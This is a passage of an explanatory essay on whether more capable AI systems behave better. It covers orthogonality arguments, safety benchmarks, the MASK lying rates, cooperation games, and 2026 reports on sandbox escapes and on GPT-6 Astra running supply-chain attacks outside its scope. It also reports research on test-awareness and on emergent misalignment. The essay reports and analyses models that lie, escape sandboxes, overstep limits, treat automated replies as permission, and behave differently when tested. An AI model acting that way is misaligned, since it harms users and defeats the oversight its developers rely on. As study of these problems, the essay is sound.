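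Aaronson also expects Yudkowsky to object that the gap between a school bully and the mathematician Évariste Galois is tiny compared with the gap between Galois and a superintelligence, so the human pattern may not extend that far. He does not answer this directly, and describes his lack of terror as partly an emotional response from someone whom bullies tormented for being clever. He put the chance that generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 per cent, so even on his view the link in humans does not guarantee that AI will be benevolent.

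### Reflecting on a goal without changing it

In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection. They argue that the usual case for AI being an existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, which means matching or exceeding people at every important kind of thinking. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. A machine with superhuman general intelligence, they argue, would also be better than us at ethics, so it should notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and reconsider.

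The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that such a machine could reflect on its goal. But it would need a standard for comparing that goal with others. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would judge every goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. Switching to protecting ecosystems would usually lead to fewer, so the machine would keep its original goal.

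There are exceptions in which a machine would change its own goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash the paperclip machine and destroy every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts protecting ecosystems as its goal. If the machine agrees, the more powerful AI will maintain a heap of paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine would rewrite its goal because that would result in more paperclips than refusing.

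Müller and Cannon also ask why an AI built to win at the board game Go should realise that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that it can consider both thoughts. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the second thought is false, and a very intelligent machine will reject it for that reason. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad without being motivated by it.

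This reply is convincing for a machine that has a single fixed goal, but it assumes that machines can have such goals. Häggström admits that his argument is slightly circular. It would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and every agent that discovered them had to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. People might not like the result if it did. If morality required only maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

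A survey gives some idea of how demanding this requirement is. Dung reports that in 2020, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks the real figure is smaller because believers in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism. These percentages show how common the views are among specialists, not how likely they are to be true.

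Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best papers in ethics and have no wish to follow their advice. In a summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, he compares such a system to a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer changed that goal, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his team, so wanting his team to win gives him a reason to keep the goal.

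People do change their deepest aims, though, and Dung considers why a superintelligence would be different. One of his answers is that our real final goals are basic drives such as eating and breathing, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This seems weak, because a man who leaves a gang after a religious conversion has changed more than how he satisfies those drives.

Dung's other answer is better because it is about how developers build AI systems. In reinforcement learning, developers can choose almost any rule for scoring the system's behaviour (the reward function). In 2016, OpenAI described a system playing a boat-racing game that learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. It became very good at scoring, but this did not give it the goal of finishing the race. Dung therefore suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but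 not in humans.

That directly challenges the second premise of the argument from people to machines, but the evidence comes mostly from narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system that handles a wide range of difficult real-world problems. If only some rewards work, general competence would place some limits on goals. He says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that certain abilities require certain goals.

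### Values as a filter

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence and values evolve together because an agent needs values in order to think. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. As animals became more intelligent, they evolved more of these filters, which direct their attention to what matters. A mind without any would have to examine every possibility. If an answer is 500 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers, which is too many for any computer to compare.

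Language models avoid this by choosing likely continuations, and Heylighen thinks they learn what is likely and what is acceptable from the same texts. A model asked to design the most efficient paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because the idea is so alien to how people write about factories. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

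Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent agent needs some way of deciding what is relevant, but it doesn't have to be a benevolent one. A pickpocket in a crowd ignores almost everything except the open handbag he can steal from. A chess program ignores most of the possible moves because it has learned which positions tend to win. To get from intelligence to benevolence, Heylighen has to rely on the decency of the human texts, and so on how developers train these models.

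Heylighen also argues that no machine could pursue a single goal as ruthlessly as the paperclip story requires, because eliminating every obstacle would mean planning for an endless list of them, including hurricanes, termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents. But an agent can do harm without a complete list, just as a burglar who sees a guard dog can deal with it without considering every other possible obstacle.

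His point about likely continuations applies best to a model that has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning makes a plan more likely if the model happens to try it and it earns a high score, even if no decent person would write it down.

### Imitation and goal-seeking

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, builds his argument on this difference. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he starts from the fact that a machine choosing its actions at random would never found a successful company or invent a new science. Something must explain how a machine that does such things finds the right actions, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

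One way a model can gain abilities is by imitation, learning to predict what a skilled person would do and then doing it. Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities this way, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not.

The other is goal-seeking, which he calls consequentialism. The machine searches for actions that will bring about particular outcomes. Byrnes says such systems are ruthless unless someone goes out of their way to prevent it, because the search will use anything that works. A rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught. A goal of making someone happy may lead the machine to drug them by force.

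People seek goals too, but most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the social instincts evolution gave us. On his account, intelligence alone does nothing to make people kind, and anyone who expects a goal-seeking machine to be kind needs to say what will replace those instincts. He hopes programmers will find a replacement, but says nobody yet knows how.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to depend on goal-seeking because imitation can't go far enough beyond what people have already done. Humanity went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone to copy. Either developers will add enough goal-seeking to language models to make them capable of something similar, or language models will never manage it and developers will turn to another kind of AI. He thinks the result would be ruthless in both cases.

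A reader commenting on the essay identified the weakest step in its argument. Developers already use a growing amount of reinforcement learning on language models, and a model that begins by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it gets better at achieving them. It might even learn to imitate how people make discoveries, including the restraint most of them show in doing so.

In his answer, Byrnes imagines millions of language models shut in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to test whether each idea achieves something, since otherwise errors would pile up. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human texts would fade, and that test would shape almost everything about the models.

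This explains why the models would have to select ideas that work, but not why they would have to ignore how the ideas work. Human scientists also keep what succeeds, and most still won't test a drug on someone who hasn't agreed to take it. Byrnes would presumably say that their social instincts stop them, and that centuries of selection for success would wear away an imitation of those instincts. That might happen in his box, where nobody is checking, but developers who keep testing a model's conduct can retrain it when the conduct gets worse.

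## Whether more capable AI systems behave better

Developers have trained hundreds of language models of very different ability, so researchers can now study the question with data as well as argument. They can treat each model as one case, as psychologists treat each person, and check whether models that score higher on tests of ability also score higher on tests of conduct.

### Safety tests that track capability

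Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared 26 chat models that are now several generations old. They gave each model a single capability score, a weighted average of its results on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, with the weights chosen to make the models' scores differ as much as possible. That score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Psychologists derive general intelligence from a set of mental tests in much the same way. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and correlated the two rankings. A positive number in the table means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

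| Test | What earns a safe score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not harming others in text adventure games | −0.50 |
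| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Weapons knowledge | Not knowing facts useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

More capable models were much better at recognising wrongdoing, but they did more harm in the adventure games and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability, while tests of propensity (how readily a model misbehaves when it can) may not. A clever swindler would also do well on a test of moral knowledge and badly on a test of propensity.

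The correlation for weapons knowledge is not evidence of how models behave, because the test rates a model as safer the less it knows. A more knowledgeable model therefore almost has to score worse.

Ren and colleagues list several plausible arguments that they think nobody should rely on without measurements. One is that cleverer machines will behave better because cleverer people do.

The study's own measurements come from only 26 models. If the models were independent, a correlation of −0.50 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.75 to −0.14. But several came from the same developer and shared much of their training, so the plausible range is wider.

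### Knowing the truth and telling it

A model that gives the wrong poverty rate may be lying or mistaken, and many tests of "truthfulness" don't distinguish the two. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model neutrally about the same fact several times to find out what it treats as true. They also put it in a situation where a false claim about that fact would be convenient, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. If its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, they count it as a lie. They don't count evasive answers as lies, or answers to questions on which the model has no consistent view.

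The researchers tested 30 models on 1,500 such cases, and most lied in more than a third of them. Among the ten models with individually listed rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (27 per cent) and Grok 2 most often (63 per cent). When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, out of role, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their scoring 84 per cent of the time.

For 27 models, Ren and colleagues could also compare the results with training compute, the amount of calculation used in training and a rough measure of capability. Compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to get more facts right but also to lie more often.

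Some of that negative correlation may come from the scoring. A model counts as lying only when it contradicts a consistent view of its own, and larger models had consistent views more often. Suppose a small model has a view on 50 questions out of 100 and lies on 25 of them, while a large model has a view on 90 and lies on 36. The large model gets the worse honesty score, even though it lies on 40 per cent of the questions it has a view on and the small model lies on 50 per cent.

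Developers' choices also seem to matter a great deal. Of two very large models, Llama 3.1 405B lied in 28 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 54 per cent. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores more to design and fine-tuning than to capability. So the results don't support the idea that larger models become honest by themselves, but they are only weak evidence that size makes a model dishonest.

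### Agreement with human moral judgements

The clearest encouraging evidence about more capable models concerns their moral opinions. The Moral Machine is an online survey in which people around the world have made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid a crash. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put up to 10,000 such dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations and calculated how strongly each of nine factors, such as a person's age or the number of people in danger, influenced the model's choices. He then treated these nine numbers as coordinates and measured the distance D between each model and the average human respondent.

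Larger models were closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. If S is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, the best-fitting curve was

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer to people (10^(−0.10) = 0.79). A developer would need a model about 1,000 times as large to halve the distance (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, and the benefit was greatest for small models.

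The trend is fairly convincing because it appears in several families of models. However, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, found that newer versions of a model were not consistently closer to human judgements. Many models also put more weight on particular principles than people do.

A model can agree with the average person and still be wrong. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that human respondents to the Moral Machine tended to spare people of higher social status. A model that gave a homeless man and an executive the same chance would therefore score as less similar to humans. Like the ETHICS test, the Moral Machine records a model's judgments about what someone should do, which may differ from how the model itself acts.

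### Language models in cooperation games

Li and Shirado tested behavior more directly, using games in which a player can give something up to benefit others. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering and usually do better at mathematics and logic. They tested four pairs of models, each pair from a single developer, and had each model play every game 100 times.

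The public goods game is the shared-pot game from Rand's experiments with people.

| Model | Share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
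| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model was less generous in every pair. When Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent.

Results from the three punishment games were less consistent. In these games a player can pay to punish someone who has been unfair, or turn down an unfair offer and lose their own share. When another player had mistreated a third party, GPT-4o punished 98 per cent of the time and o1 only 59 per cent. But DeepSeek's reasoning model punished every time, slightly more often than its ordinary model did. Reasoning mostly made the models less willing to bear a cost for other players; it didn't make them aggressive.

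In the last experiment, groups of four models played the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. People with high reasoning scores, by contrast, built up cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the people knew how likely another round was, while Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

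It's also unclear what the games measure, since a model has no use for points. A reasoning model may treat a one-shot prisoner's dilemma as an exam question, to which the textbook answer is "defect". In one trial, GPT-4o wrote itself a list of steps that ended with ensuring its own self-interest, though nobody had asked it to be selfish. The table also shows that reasoning is far from the only influence on cooperation. Claude cooperated in over 90 per cent of games even when it reasoned first, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even though it used no extended reasoning.

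### Reports on the newest models

The models in these games date from 2024 and early 2025. Evidence on newer models comes mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Since April 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, has rated each major model for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

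In its June system cards, Anthropic (2026) rated this risk very low for Mythos 5, after correcting a summary that had listed it as "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, which belongs to a less capable line of models, gives the same rating but puts the risk above that of earlier Sonnets. In July, Anthropic also rated the risk very low for Opus 5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic added that the risk was higher than for any model it had released before Mythos Preview in April. In September, Anthropic raised the rating to low for Mythos 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also rates the risk low.

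Anthropic has also tested five of its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from the rest of the computer. Most of the tasks were impossible to complete without breaking out. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks in which each model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

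| Model | Month in 2026 | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk | Broke out of the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | April | Very low | – |
| Mythos 5 | June | Very low | 39% |
| Opus 5 | July | Very low | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Low | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Low | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | – | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Low | 3.1% |

The rate of breaking out fell by more than 90% between June and November, while the models became more capable. Yet Anthropic's risk rating went up. Anthropic explains in the card for Mythos 5.1 that it had become less certain how its models behave because some of them had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

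Greater capability probably didn't cause the improvement in the sandbox. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 came out three weeks apart, and Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many tests of ability. Yet Mythos 5.1 broke out of the sandbox more than six times as often as Opus 5.5. Two models of similar capability would be unlikely to differ so much unless they were trained differently.

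Whether a model counts as better behaved also depends on the test. In one comparison of AI agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often, though it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, but slightly worse than the less capable Opus 5.

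Anthropic admits that such comparisons have limits. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company as saying that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Mowshowitz, who reviews each new system card, accepts the low risk rating for Mythos 5.2 only tentatively. He complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then sets its risk ratings largely by feel.

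In an independent comparison of OpenAI's models, however, the more capable models behaved worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave them a security exercise in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack software outside its scope. It switched off the filters that normally block GPT-6 Astra from carrying out cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people use, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks.

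Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes some incidents involving Anthropic's models to similar "motivated reasoning", along with poor security and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A more capable system can presumably find better excuses, as a clever person can.

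In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the Italian news site Punto Informatico links the decision to the behaviour AISI found.

### Ability and propensity

AISI's figures seem to show that Astra is almost five times as willing to attack as Sol, but they count completed attacks. A model completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds:

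rate of completed attacks = chance of trying × chance of succeeding once it tries

AISI would have seen the same two rates if Sol and Astra had both tried in 30 per cent of runs, with Sol succeeding in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent. In that case, the models would differ only in ability. If both instead succeeded in 80 per cent of their attempts, Sol must have tried in about 8 per cent of runs and Astra in about 37 per cent, and they would differ only in propensity.

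The two models do differ greatly in ability. AISI later asked several models to break into a well-defended simulated company network. Hacking was the assigned task, so success showed skill rather than misconduct. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network had no security staff watching it, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, but Sol had the same advantages and didn't use them.

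Ability therefore probably explains much of the gap in completed attacks. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because AISI also saw Astra engage more often in misconduct short of a complete attack, such as deceiving developers, which takes some skill but less. Counting attempts, including clumsy ones, would measure propensity better than counting successes.

For the same reason, a weak model's clean record, like the beginner salesman's, is poor evidence of how the model would behave if it were stronger. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but that could be because it had no tendency to act outside the exercise or because it lacked the ability.

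### More safety training for stronger models

Developers worry most about their strongest models, so those models tend to get the most safety training and testing. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from that month to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company wanted to improve its security and raise its alignment standards first, and that it moved dozens of employees from developing models to work such as cybersecurity and monitoring. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it.

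If the new model behaves well, it will add to the correlation between capability and good conduct, though its good behavior will be due to the work done on its conduct. The improvement in the sandbox tests may have a similar explanation, since most of it came after Anthropic had disclosed the incidents and begun to change its practices. This kind of correlation lasts only as long as developers keep putting in the effort, because a developer that cut its safety budget could build an equally capable model that behaved worse.

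A developer's choice of which models to release can also produce a correlation between capability and good conduct. Suppose that half of all the models a company trains behave well, whatever their ability. It releases every weak model, because they can't do much damage, but only those strong models that pass its conduct tests. If the tests work, all of its released strong models will behave well, but only half of its weak ones will. Anyone who studied only released models would conclude that capability improves conduct. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra removed the kind of model that would count against that conclusion. Selection had the opposite effect at the hospital, where hiring on skill and kindness combined created a false trade-off between them.

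### Models that notice the test

A capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of this more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company realises.

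A hypothetical example shows how this could reverse a comparison. Suppose an older model notices 10 per cent of tests and a newer one 60 per cent, and both behave perfectly whenever they notice. When they don't notice, the older model misbehaves in 6 per cent of cases and the newer one in 10 per cent.

| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests it notices | 10% | 60% |
| Misconduct when it notices nothing | 6% | 10% |
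| Misconduct in tests | 5.4% | 4% |
| Misconduct in real use | 6% | 10% |

The newer model looks better in the tests and behaves worse outside them.

But the error could also go the other way, because a model that realises it is in a simulation might attack more freely, knowing that nobody will get hurt. AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results on Astra, but thinks it possible that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. Its transcripts and earlier incidents support that judgement, as do Anthropic's incidents, in which models got into real systems.

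### Random errors and consistent aims

The danger of misconduct also depends on whether a capable model misbehaves at random or keeps working towards the same bad end. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by how coherently they behaved. The more intelligent ones seemed less coherent, or more of a "hot mess", as he put it. If this is true of machines, a superintelligence that single-mindedly pursues one bad goal is less likely than Bostrom's examples suggest.

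Those were only people's impressions, so Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, measured coherence directly. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. An archer whose arrows land 3 centimetres to the left on average, with a variance of 1, has an error of 3² + 1 = 10, of which 10 per cent is variance. Another archer is 1 centimetre off on average and has a variance of 4, so her error is 1² + 4 = 5, of which 80 per cent is variance. She is the better shot, but her misses are less consistent. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

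On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. The effect of model size depended on the task. Within one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

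This is some comfort, but their measure compares separate runs and does not show how purposeful a model is within one. Suppose that a model should never attack, and score each run 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If it attacks in a share p of runs, the average squared error is p, of which p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. The incoherence is then

p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

For Astra's 29.2 per cent, 71 per cent of the error counts as random by this measure, although a completed supply-chain attack takes a series of steps that all serve the same end. Any rare misconduct will count as incoherent, however carefully the model plans it. The finding therefore makes it less likely that a model pursues the same bad goal in every run, but a model that pursues a bad goal in one run out of 100 could still cause serious harm.

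### When better behaviour brings more risk

Anthropic faced this problem of rare but serious misconduct with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026 as its most capable model so far. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the system card, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had ever released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. *Overview*, from the same series, reports better results on nearly all of the card's safety measures.

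The card uses a comparison, quoted by a user of the forum Hacker News (2026), to explain how both claims can be true. An experienced mountain guide is more careful than a novice, but her clients may face more danger overall because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more dangerous places.

Expected harm is the frequency of misconduct multiplied by the harm it does. The sandbox tests can supply frequencies for an example. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the rate of breaking out fell from 39 to 3.1 per cent. Suppose that the newer model can do 20 times as much damage when it misbehaves, and that people give it three times as many risky tasks because it is more useful. (Both of those numbers are invented.)

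| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misconduct per 100 risky tasks | 39 | 3.1 |
| Harm per incident | 1 | 20 |
| Expected harm per 100 risky tasks | 39 | 62 |
| Number of risky tasks | 100 | 300 |
| Total expected harm | 39 | 186 |

The newer model misbehaves much less often, but its total expected harm is almost five times as high. With the same number of tasks for both models, the newer one would be safer only if each incident did less than 12.6 times as much damage (39 divided by 3.1).

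Misconduct is presumably far rarer in real use than in a sandbox that Anthropic weakened on purpose, and the ratio between the two models' rates may also differ. More capable models also prevent some harm, because they make fewer careless mistakes and can help find and fix the weaknesses that an attacker would use. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 90 per cent of a large set of known software flaws, compared with 81 per cent for Opus 5.5.

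Developers can also reduce the harm from each incident without changing how a model behaves, by restricting what it can access and stopping it when it goes wrong. AISI thinks secure sandboxes and monitoring may be necessary for models like Astra, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

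## Whether models learn the human link from human text

Most of the causes that link ability to good conduct in people can't act on a language model directly, because it has no childhood, salary or neighbours. But those causes affect what people write, and a model learns from their writing. Someone who answers technical questions accurately on a forum may also be patient with beginners, and a model that learns this pattern can better predict that person's next reply. If developers then train the model to be accurate, it may also become more patient.

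A model trained on human text could learn a real correlation between competence and benevolence in people, but it could also learn writers' mistakes about that correlation. A model trained on admiring biographies of kings would learn that able kings were also kind, even if the biographers believed this only because of the halo effect, while one trained on thrillers about brilliant villains would learn that able people tend to be cruel.

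### What insecure code teaches a model

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can cause many other kinds. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and gets code with a security flaw that the user never asked for and the answer never mentions.

They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. Quanta Magazine's *The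 AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked one such model for three philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two other sets of examples. One had the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned. They suggested that the stated purpose mattered because it explained the insecure code without implying bad intent.

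Later studies found that training on the teaching examples can also produce misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained the newer GPT-4.1 on these examples and again found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they worded the questions like the training examples, with a note that the material was for a class, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3 per cent. In a smaller open model, Nadaf found 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the teaching version, so the request for teaching material did not reduce misalignment in that model.

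### Working out who would write this

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers the explanation that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it is first trained on, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. An assistant that puts security flaws in code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, and malicious characters in human writing do many other bad things.

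Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that 94 per cent of the assistants a model can imitate are competent and honest, 5 per cent are careless and 1 per cent are malicious. On any one task, the honest assistant leaves an unmentioned flaw 1 per cent of the time, the careless one 30 per cent and the malicious one 90 per cent. After each flawed example, Bayes' rule gives every character a new share:

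new share = (old share × chance of a flaw) / (sum of the same product for all three characters)

| Flawed examples in a row | Honest and competent | Careless | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| 2 | 1% | 35% | 64% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

An unbroken run of flaws suggests malice rather than the carelessness that a single flaw would suggest. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so their shares would hardly change. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to describe training purely as updating on evidence, because training also adds things that the original model lacked.

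There is some evidence for such characters inside models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad examples, then strengthened or weakened them. The feature with the most control over misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better. Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm.

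Nadaf found a similar structure in an open model before it was fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour. He had the model process the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. When he blocked those differences throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in the examples, so the blocking may have stopped it from learning much of anything.

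*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. An OpenAI experiment counts against this. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had much less safety training to lose.

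### Incompetent work and dishonest work

Insecure code is both incompetent work and a betrayal of the user. If merely incompetent work had the same effect, that would suggest that models have learned a link between competence and benevolence. If only deceitful or harmful work has that effect, they have instead learned that people who behave badly in one way tend to behave badly in others.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance, science and mathematics, and all eight sets made it broadly misaligned. The model trained on bad car advice, for example, told a user to rob a bank when they needed money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The mistakes were deliberate, because the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write wrong answers, so these results don't show that incompetence alone is enough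 to cause misalignment.

The researchers also trained models on mistakes that people had made naturally, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 pieces of insecure code from public software projects. As long as a model stayed coherent, under 1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. The insecure code is the more informative case, because training on deliberately written insecure code does cause misalignment. However, models trained on human answers often became incoherent after only 5 to 10 steps of training, so the coherent ones may not have had time to learn much from the mistakes.

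Later in 2026, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues ran a more careful test with harmless errors. In *Knowingly Wrong*, they collected wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, and sorted them into five levels from nearly right to nonsensical. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on each level. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors and more than 60 per cent after training on the worst. Models trained on correct answers did not change.

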